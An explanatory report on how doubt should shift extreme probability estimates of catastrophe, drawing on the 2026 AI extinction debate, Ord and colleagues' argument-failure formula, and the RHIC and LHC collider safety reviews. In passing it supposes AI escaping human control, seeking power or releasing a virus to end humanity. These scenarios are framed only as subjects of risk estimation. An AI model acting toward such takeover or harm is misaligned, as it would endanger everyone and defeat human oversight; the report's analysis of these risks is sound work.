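# Forecasting catastrophe under deep uncertainty: when doubt should move an extreme probability toward the middle

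## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Forecasting catastrophe means putting a probability on a disaster that has few precedents or none, such as a nuclear war, a particle accelerator that destroys the Earth, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. People who give such an event a very high or very low probability often hear that the future is too uncertain to justify it and that they should move toward 50%, which this report calls moderation. Whether uncertainty justifies moderation is an old question in philosophy, statistics and risk analysis. It reached a mass audience in September 2026 because of one figure about AI.

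### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate was about future systems. Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, but worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which nobody yet has a clear way to align.

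The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, about the 10%. As quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", because humans have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. He also dismissed 1% as foolish, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. He thus claimed to know enough to reject 1%, though not enough to defend 10%. In an earlier interview reported by Fortune, he had similarly said that the chance of AI taking control is very likely above 1% and below 99%, and had called his own estimate of 10% to 20% a "wild guess".

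Critics took the admission of ignorance as a reason to reject the number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, a software engineer, pointed out that epidemiologists arguing about Covid-19 had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare, whereas nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk 2026) drew the same contrast with weather forecasts and air-crash statistics, and called the AI figure "a hunch with a percent sign". *Enough predictions* (Scribner 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said on a *New York Times* podcast that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science". Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips on which AI companies run their models, but Gold and Shendruk make the same objection without one.

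Hinton replied to Huang in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The comparison is a good reply to someone who accepts the 10% but is not worried by it. Because the risk of a bus crash can be estimated from accident records, the comparison does little to answer Gold and Shendruk, who deny that anyone has grounds for the 10%.

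Gold's remedy is to warn people without giving a number, which raises the separate question of whether to state a probability at all. Withdrawing a number is easy to confuse with lowering it. A reader who learns that the 10% estimate has no data behind it may conclude that the risk must be close to zero, but that estimate has no data behind it either.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, took a different position. In his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 16, 2026), he says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular view. He had nevertheless agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, was setting up, because he did not know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, wanted many people to think about the problem.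 Gowers calculates that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation does not require an estimate of the total risk, but it does depend on whether mathematicians could achieve a cut of that size, which is no easier to estimate.

People disagree partly because they are talking about different events. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, means literal extinction to some speakers and the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control to others. Deadlines vary as well. Hubinger spoke of a decade, which Shendruk changed to "by 2030". Constantin gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction over the coming decades. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in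 *The Problem*, quote Hinton as putting a 10% chance on extinction within twenty years. If the yearly risk is constant, that is about 5% per decade, or half of Hubinger's minimum. The event and its deadline must be fixed before anyone can say that doubt should raise or lower a probability.

### Which way doubt pushes

Let X be a catastrophe with a definite deadline. Suppose someone gives X a probability close to 0 or 1, and then finds a reason for doubt. The question is whether the probability should move, and if so, in which direction and how far.

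Becoming less certain can mean becoming more alarmed, although people often hear "be less certain" as "be less alarmed". A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance is 99.9% sure that it will not happen, so one who becomes less sure has to raise that figure, while a forecaster at 99% has to lower theirs. In the AI debate, becoming less sure would lower the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and raise that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Scribner's explainer on p(doom), and LeCun considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

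Moving toward 50% would raise Hubinger's estimate too, if it is near the 10% he named. A critic who cites uncertainty against the 10% and expects a smaller number is therefore relying on something besides uncertainty, perhaps a belief that new technologies rarely end in disaster or that extinction is hard to bring about. Either belief may be correct, but each is a claim about the world that needs its own support.

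Doubt can also move an estimate past 50% to the other side. Bensinger and colleagues record that in April 2024 Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but usually gave 10% to 20% because other people he knew thought it was lower and he wanted to take their opinions into account. If his own estimate was, say, 55%, moving to 15% took him further from 50%, because his colleagues' estimates were below it. Where a doubter ends up depends on what the doubter falls back on, and 50% is only one candidate.

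### Credence, calibration and odds

A credence is a probability understood as a degree of belief, which a person can have about an event that will happen once or never. Someone with a credence of 10% that a certain bridge will close this year should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it closes. Gold calls the AI figures "subjective credences" and means it as a criticism. As a description it is accurate, and it fits LeCun's low estimate as well as Hubinger's. (A ticket on human extinction is a poor investment at any price, since nobody would be left to collect, so betting markets offer little help here.)

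Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 200 events is well calibrated at 10% if about 20 of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and more extreme probabilities require more of them, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 events expects only one to happen. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made experts accountable by having them define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If everyone is still here in 2036, a person who had said 0.1% gave that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and a person who had said 10% gave it 90%, so survival favours the first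 over the second by a factor of only 1.11.

Odds express a probability p as p/(1−p), the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A credence of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Odds are convenient because updating them on evidence takes only multiplication. If an observation is nine times as likely when X is coming as when it is not, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence) multiplies the odds on X by nine. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, and the credence rises from 10% to 50%.

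Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They equal zero at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about +2.2 at 90%, and they have no limit in either direction. Equal distances on this scale represent equal strengths of evidence. The step from 50% to 90% is as long as the step from 90% to 98.8%, because each takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of nine to one. Reaching an extreme credence from 50% therefore takes strong evidence. Moving to 99.99% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 9,999 to one, equivalent to more than thirteen independent observations that each double the odds. Moving to 0.1% takes about ten that each halve them.

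One crude way to moderate a probability is to halve its log-odds. The factor of one half is arbitrary, but it shows how the same amount of doubt changes different starting probabilities.

| Stated credence | Odds | Log-odds | Credence after halving the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 90.9% |
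| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 9.2 | 99.0% |

The optimist's probability of catastrophe rises about thirtyfold from 0.1%. The pessimist's falls from 99% by less than a tenth, although the chance of escape grows from 1% to about 9%. If a decision depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is, the same doubt affects the optimist's decision much more.

### Deep uncertainty

Gold and Shendruk's contrast between events with a statistical record and events without one goes back to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting outcomes in a large group of similar cases. A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, and thought most important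 business decisions were of this kind. He held that people in such situations still have opinions about the odds. A businessman forms the best estimate he can and may also judge how likely it is to be correct.

The standard definition of "deep uncertainty" comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. They applied the term to situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that describes how the system works, the probabilities to put into the model, or how to value the possible outcomes. For policy over a century, they proposed testing each option against a great many computer-generated futures and looking for one that does tolerably well across most of them.

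This definition is wider than Knight's because it covers disagreement as well as ignorance, and also doubt about the model itself, which is considerable in the case of AI. Gowers recalls that in January 2025 his main argument against extinction risk was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts his arguments from that time among the first that come to mind, and says they have well-known replies, which have replies of their own. People who disagree about whether an AI can want things disagree about what kind of thing an AI system is, and better statistics would not settle that. The third item, how to value outcomes, has little bearing on how probable a catastrophe is, though it matters a good deal to what people should do about it.

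Deep uncertainty describes a situation. It leaves open what a person in that situation should believe, and part of the difficulty is that "the future is very uncertain" can mean at least four things:

- The argument may be wrong: the reasoning behind the estimate may rest on a false theory, a bad model or a slip in the calculation.
- One has no evidence: nothing that the forecaster knows favours one possibility over another.
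- One's distribution over a quantity is broad: a forecaster may, for example, think that superintelligence could arrive at any time between two and fifty years from now.
- Experts disagree: informed people look at much the same facts and give probabilities as far apart as Yampolskiy's and LeCun's.

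## The chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong

An estimate of catastrophe usually comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how that possibility affects the estimate. Its example is a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. However careful the report is, that figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall chance must also consider how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is unsound.

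### The formula and its bounds

Let A stand for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is unsound". By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

The vertical bar means "given". P(X|A) is the figure in the report, and P(A) is the chance that the argument behind it is sound. P(¬A), which equals 1 − P(A), is the chance of argument failure. P(X|¬A) is the fallback probability, or how likely a person would consider the catastrophe after learning that the argument had failed. The formula is a theorem, so people can disagree only about the numbers they put into it, and the fallback probability is usually the hardest to judge.

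In the example from Ord and colleagues, the report looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term of the formula then contributes just under one in a billion, and the second contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. It would hardly change if that estimate were one in a trillion, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

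The blogger Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, drew the same distinction between the confidence a model yields and the confidence a person should have after allowing for mistakes in the model. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If a programming bug has made the output worthless, a person who knows nothing else about the race should go back to 50%. Doubt about the model pulls toward 50% here only because the election has two candidates and the person has no other information. Alexander adds in a footnote that incumbents in the US Congress win about 90% of the time. Someone who knows this should fall back to 90%.

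The general rule is easier to see with shorter symbols. Write p for the stated estimate, w for the chance of argument failure and f for the fallback probability. The formula becomes

P(X) = (1−w)p + wf = p + w(f−p).

The estimate moves a fraction w of the way from p to f. Since f is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the result lies between (1−w)p, when f is 0, and (1−w)p + w, when f is 1. The table applies a 20% chance of argument failure to different estimates.

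| Stated estimate | Result if the fallback is 1% | If it is 50% | If it is 95% | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 89% | 98% | 79% to 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 18% | 27% | 8% to 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% | 19% | 0.08% to 20% |

Two people each put the probability of a catastrophe at 99% because of an argument, and each accepts a 20% chance that the argument is mistaken. The first would still put it at 95% without the argument, so she has almost no reason to lower her estimate. The second has no other grounds for concern and would fall back to 1%, so he should lower his by about twenty points.

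The bounds also limit how far a critic can move an estimate by pointing to possible mistakes. Bringing an estimate of 99% down to 50% requires at least a 49.5% chance that the argument fails, and that is enough only if catastrophe is impossible when it fails. If the chance of catastrophe would still be 10%, the required chance of failure is 55%. The critic must then claim that the argument is probably wrong, which is much stronger than claiming that it might be. Very low estimates are more sensitive to possible mistakes. If the chance of catastrophe would be 50% when the argument fails, a 20% chance of failure raises an estimate of 0.1% to about 10%.

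Doubt can raise or lower an estimate in the middle of the scale, depending entirely on the fallback. Doubt about the reasoning behind Hubinger's 10% lowers the figure for someone whose fallback is 1% and raises it for someone whose fallback is 50%. The formula doesn't determine the fallback, which has to come from past cases or other arguments.

### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and calculations. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts from a theory of gravity. From the observed positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, the astronomer builds a model, and then computes the asteroid's path. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes although it fails for electrons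 in atoms. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculations are correct, then

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C).

Writing P(C) on its own assumes that arithmetic errors are no more likely when the theory or model is bad. But the model's adequacy depends on the theory, so its probability stays conditional.

The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1, 1954 were expert physicists at Los Alamos who knew that a mistake could kill people. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model failed because it left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

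Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. The nineteenth-century physicist calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered. Leaving it out today would be a flaw in the model, but in Kelvin's day the gap was in physics itself, so checking his work would not have exposed it.

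Arguments sometimes fail, but it is harder to establish how often. Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as one guide. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in the MEDLINE database. Using a statistical model, Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so this range probably understates how often papers contain them.

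Ord and colleagues estimate how often people miscalculate using data from hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to get simple sums right. Across several studies, errors affected a median of about 5% of drug administrations, and 15% to 40% of those were errors in the dose, so about 1% to 2% of administrations had a dosing error. Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate for risk analysts, because they have more time than a nurse on a busy ward and are probably better at arithmetic. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription.

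None of these rates comes from assessments of catastrophic risk, and many of the errors, such as a wrong third decimal place, would not change a conclusion. The formula uses the rate of errors large enough to invalidate the estimate, and there are no statistics on that rate. The available figures make it hard to defend a one-in-a-million chance of failure for a long technical argument, but they are not enough to determine whether the right figure is 0.1% or 5%.

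Model builders sometimes list such failures themselves. In the blog post *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020), a forecaster of that year's US presidential election named several things that could make the 96% estimate wrong but were not included in it, such as vote suppression and "bugs in our code and conceptual errors in our model".

### The collider at Brookhaven

The best-documented case of faulty arguments behind estimates of catastrophe comes from particle accelerator safety. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it could make a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with negative charge would attract and absorb nuclei, and might eventually consume the Earth.

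The usual answer was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. Any strangelet produced when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in its next collision. At RHIC, where two beams meet head-on, a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

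They therefore looked for slow strangelets in nature. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, and a slow strangelet from such a collision would stay in the surrounding gas, which may later collapse into a star. The strangelet would then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding another 50%. Dar and colleagues used this to derive an upper limit of 10⁻¹⁹ on the chance that any one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of disaster was below two in a billion a year.

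Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a calculation or modelling error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. Whether this matters for safety again depends on the fallback. With a 0.3% chance of failure, the second term of the formula exceeds two in a billion if the fallback is above about one in 1.5 million.

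Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this does not follow, because a risk of two in a billion a year would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. Another group, which Brookhaven had asked to review the dangers, at first wrote of "a comfortable margin of error" for a bound of about one in 10,000, but withdrew such remarks after Kent criticized them. Kent's published article also mistakenly doubled one of the group's bounds, which he corrected only in 2015.

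After RHIC had been running for five years, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a different flaw. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that planets usually survive. Tegmark and Bostrom instead estimated the risk from when the Earth formed. If some natural process often destroyed planets, most civilizations would arise early in the universe's history, before their planets were destroyed. The Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so such destruction must be rare, at most about once per billion years. They assumed that accelerators are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to trigger a disaster, which puts the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

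Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that this correction contained "a fundamental error". If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's age. Kent also noted that more cautious assumptions reduce the factor of a thousand to ten. His main objection applies less strongly to vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower energy state, because a region that had already decayed could not later form a habitable planet. Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their method for vacuum decay, because observations of other planets and distant stars still intact already limited the danger from strangelets and black holes.

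This qualification also weakens one use Ord and colleagues make of the episode. They correctly write that RHIC ran for five years "on the strength of a flawed safety report", but the flaw mostly concerned vacuum decay. It hardly affected the strangelet bound, because that relied on counting explosions of other stars.

The flaws in the safety case were not evidence that RHIC was dangerous. Brookhaven's review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), stated that "evading the bounds does not make dangerous strangelet production more likely". Physicists had separate theoretical reasons to doubt that stable, negatively charged strangelets exist or that RHIC could make them. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, accepted that his criticisms did not affect those reasons. The theoretical reasons therefore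 belong in the fallback probability and keep it low. But Kent warned against treating the theoretical and astronomical cases as independent, because the astronomical bounds also rely on theoretical assumptions. A surprise in the physics of strangelets could undermine both cases.

### Independent arguments for the Large Hadron Collider

The next dispute concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Some theories with extra dimensions of space imply that it could make microscopic black holes. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), considered black holes, strangelets and other hypothetical objects and found "no associated risks". Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined black holes in detail in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They gave several arguments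 for safety, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

The safety argument starts from the prediction that a microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, the emission of particles that quantum theory predicts for all black holes. Nobody has observed this radiation, so the argument also covers the case in which it does not exist. A black hole from the LHC would usually begin with an electric charge, which it could lose only by a process that depends on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation. If Hawking radiation does not exist, the black hole should therefore stay charged. Cosmic rays would also have made charged black holes, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them, yet both still exist.

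Finally they suppose that black holes are stable and also lose their charge. Neutral ones from cosmic rays would fly through the Earth, whereas a slow one from the LHC might stay and grow, so the Earth's survival is no longer evidence of safety. The outcome depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions alter gravity. If it is under about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to become dangerous. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, yet astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap widely and cover every possible distance.

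The LHC safety case fails only if all three of its arguments fail, so adding another independent argument strengthens it. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The RHIC argument was a chain in which one bad step could invalidate the conclusion, so it became weaker with each added step.

The arguments are not fully independent, however. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, note that Hawking radiation involves the black hole's horizon in a way that the loss of charge does not. If something unexpected about horizons prevented evaporation, black holes might still shed their charge, and the first two arguments would then fail together. If the second argument has a 50% chance of failing once the first has failed, the chance that all three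 fail rises from one in a million to one in 20,000. The argument from dense stars seems the most independent, because it depends on how matter behaves at distances where physicists have tested their theories well.

Sokolov and Pshirkov also found that Giddings and Mangano had simplified one calculation by giving every black hole the lowest possible mass. For the collider Sokolov and Pshirkov studied, a proposed machine about seven times as powerful as the LHC, the same simplification would reduce the estimated number of black holes trapped in the Earth to between 50% and 70% of the correct figure. An error of that size makes no difference to an argument with large margins. The astronomical comparisons change for the more powerful collider, so physicists cannot simply apply the LHC's safety case to it.

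Ord and colleagues praised the thoroughness of the LHC safety work but did not think it sufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster given an unsound case had to be below 0.15%. They considered it "overly bold" to assume so low a value without a further argument.

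This is the weakest point in their treatment of the LHC, because there is such an argument. A reader commenting on Alexander's essay pointed out that the same body of theory that suggests the LHC could make black holes also implies that they evaporate. If that theory is nonsense, there is little reason to expect black holes. A disaster would require the theory to be wrong about evaporation, right about production and wrong about the dense stars. On that view the fallback is far below 0.15%. The reply does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of, but without a proposed mechanism those are hard to distinguish from the dangers of any other new experiment.

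### Objections to the formula

Practically any estimate that could replace one in a billion is higher, and practically any that could replace an estimate very close to 1 is lower, so allowing for a mistake in the argument moves these extreme estimates toward the middle. Some object that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high as too low, so allowing for it should change nothing. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in the middle of the scale. To show why it fails for extreme ones, Alexander gives the example of a person who hallucinates an angel declaring that the incumbent has a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody would adopt that figure on the grounds that the angel was as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

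A tiny probability can stay the same even when the argument behind it is in doubt. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The organizers may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance given a rigged draw is still one in a billion. In the formula, f equals p, so w does not affect the estimate. Alexander allows an exception. If the organizers might declare everyone a winner and divide the prize, a failure of the usual assumptions would favour Bob, and most of his chance of "winning" may come from that possibility.

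The lottery also shows that people can reasonably assign probabilities below one in a million, which some treat as a natural limit on human confidence. *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him substantially more than the LHC, so he evidently put the LHC's risk below that level. Such confidence requires both a good argument and a low probability to fall back on if that argument fails. In Bob's case, the fallback probability is low because there are a billion equal alternatives. For a catastrophe, someone has to explain why it would still be improbable if the main argument for safety failed.

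Another worry is that the reasoning would rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and the stakes would be as high as for a collider. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for the pencil, and it implies that decisions in general depend on the difference between the risk of acting and the risk of not acting. Kent similarly notes that collider discoveries might one day save many lives, and that even a small chance of this can be weighed against a small chance of disaster.

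The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it, which might itself be wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take reports at face value. A reported probability of one in a billion then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is a tenth of their own answer but still a hundred times the reported figure. A sceptic can doubt the 90%, and then doubt that doubt, but every resulting estimate is a weighted average of one in a billion and one in a million, so it stays near the upper figure unless almost all the weight is on the lower one.

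### Arguments without a calculation

The collider arguments consist of equations and measurements that other physicists could check line by line. Arguments about AI mostly consist of claims in ordinary language, such as that a sufficiently capable system would seek power. We can't count errors in these claims the way we can count dosing errors. The main worry is that their concepts are wrong, which people often discover only when they see a real system that doesn't fit them.

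Alexander suggests asking how much one would trust other arguments of the same kind. He thinks a simple argument in a complicated field deserves at most 99% confidence. Such an argument can therefore lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe by at most a factor of 100, whatever figure it yields. His example is the claim, based on cosmic rays, that the probability of an LHC disaster is below one in 10²⁰. That version of the argument did not account for the difference in speed between black holes produced by cosmic rays and those produced in a collider.

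He also describes a creationist who put the odds against a living cell arising by chance at 10^4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well have been correct, but the calculation assumed that a cell's proteins had to come together at random in a single step. Biologists don't think life began that way, so the number had no bearing on the question. A very extreme result from an informal argument is often a sign that its author has not accounted for the chance that they asked the wrong question.

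*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, by Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Samotsvety, applies this kind of doubt to high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. Sempere recommends starting with a model's probability, asking whether the model's concepts are sound enough to support a chain of inferences, and then estimating the risk if they are not. This is the formula of Ord and colleagues, with an emphasis on concepts.

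Sempere distrusts long chains of argument because many of the arguments he first absorbed were about idealized reasoning machines or much-improved versions of an early AI program, and he does not know which of them carry over to systems built by deep learning. He also thinks that some claims are true of an arbitrarily powerful AI but a poor guide to the next few decades. He compares them to the case for funding government by taxing the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, so the tax appears not to distort anyone's decisions. This reasoning has persuaded many people, but officials have to measure the value of land, which can introduce inefficiency.

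If an argument has ten steps, each 95% likely to hold given the ones before, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. Whether that counts against a high estimate of AI risk depends on whether the steps form a single chain or there are several separate routes to disaster, as there were several separate arguments for the safety of the LHC. Sempere reports that people with high estimates insist there are several routes, and that Nate Soares, one of them, regards multiplying along a chain as a biased method. Sempere leans toward the single chain but would give some weight to each view. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over this question, which the error rates of scientific papers do not help answer.

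His other main point is that a newcomer who weighs the published arguments will find them tilted toward the view that AI is dangerous. A small, intelligent group has spent years developing the case for that view, and he knows of no group that has put as much effort into the opposing case. People who hear the case for danger and think it absurd usually go and do something else, so the best objections may remain unwritten. Sempere quotes a member of Samotsvety who compares this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics.

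Bayes' theorem shows how much a persuasive argument should change an estimate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a persuasive case for danger would exist if AI were going to cause a catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it were not, because a motivated group would probably find one anyway. Coming across such a case then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only 1.5, which raises a credence of 10% to about 14%. These numbers are made up, but they show why an argument can seem overwhelming and still be weak evidence. People who can check the argument's steps should discount it less, because they have more to go on than the fact that clever people produced a convincing case.

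The quoted forecaster admits that scientific theories that start with a few enthusiasts and turn out to be right follow the same pattern. Selection can also favour arguments that an activity is safe. Ord and colleagues warn that an analyst who hopes to find an activity safe is liable to build a model that shows it to be safe, and that a protester is liable to do the reverse. A company that sells AI systems has reasons to look for reassuring arguments, so a reader who discounts only the alarming ones introduces a new bias.

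Sempere puts the probability of doom at about 10%. He also writes that the higher a probability is, the more "unknown unknowns" should shift it toward 50%, but a shift toward 50% could not take anyone from 80% to 10%. Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong could do so only if that chance were very high and the fallback probability were low. With a fallback of 1%, the chance would have to be about 89%. Someone who moves from 80% to 10% this way thinks the case for 80% is very likely unsound, and should be ready to say where it goes wrong.

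Criticism can sometimes help a person estimate the chance that an argument is wrong, as when Gowers met the standard replies to his argument about whether an AI has wants. Ord and colleagues recommend organizing such criticism in advance, with one team of experts trying to assess the risk objectively and another trying to show that the danger is real. The teams repeatedly exchange objections and revise their models. For an argument that AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, the second team would have to argue for safety, and paying it to do so for several years would provide the opposition that Sempere found missing.

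## Whether ignorance justifies fifty per cent

A person who doubts the main argument about a catastrophe has to fall back on some other probability. When nothing else seems to bear on the question, people tend to choose either 50%, because the event is completely unknown, or a number near zero, because it is only one of the many things that could happen. Both answers came up in 2023, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander disagreed about the risk from AI.

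### The exchange between Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea what those technologies would lead to. He expects AI to change society on a similar scale and recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as unlikely. Extinction is then a "distant possibility", like every other future that anyone might imagine. His argument runs as follows:

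1. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology.
2. AI is a radical technology.
3. So every specific future with AI in it is unlikely.
4. Extinction by AI is one specific future.
5. So extinction by AI is unlikely.

Some critics deny that radical technologies are so unpredictable. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* objects that Cowen also considered recent AI progress unpredictable, but that the people who predicted it are the ones now worried about controlling AI. Their correct predictions are only weak evidence against Cowen, because forecasting what a technology will be able to do is easier than forecasting how it will affect society.

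The weaker premise is that extinction is one specific future. A story in which an AI releases a particular virus in a particular year is specific. Extinction covers that story and every other in which nobody survives, and survival covers the rest. If there were a hundred equally likely stories and forty ended in extinction, each story would have a 1% chance and extinction would have a 40% chance. Someone who is agnostic about which story will come true therefore still needs to know how many end in extinction to work out its probability.

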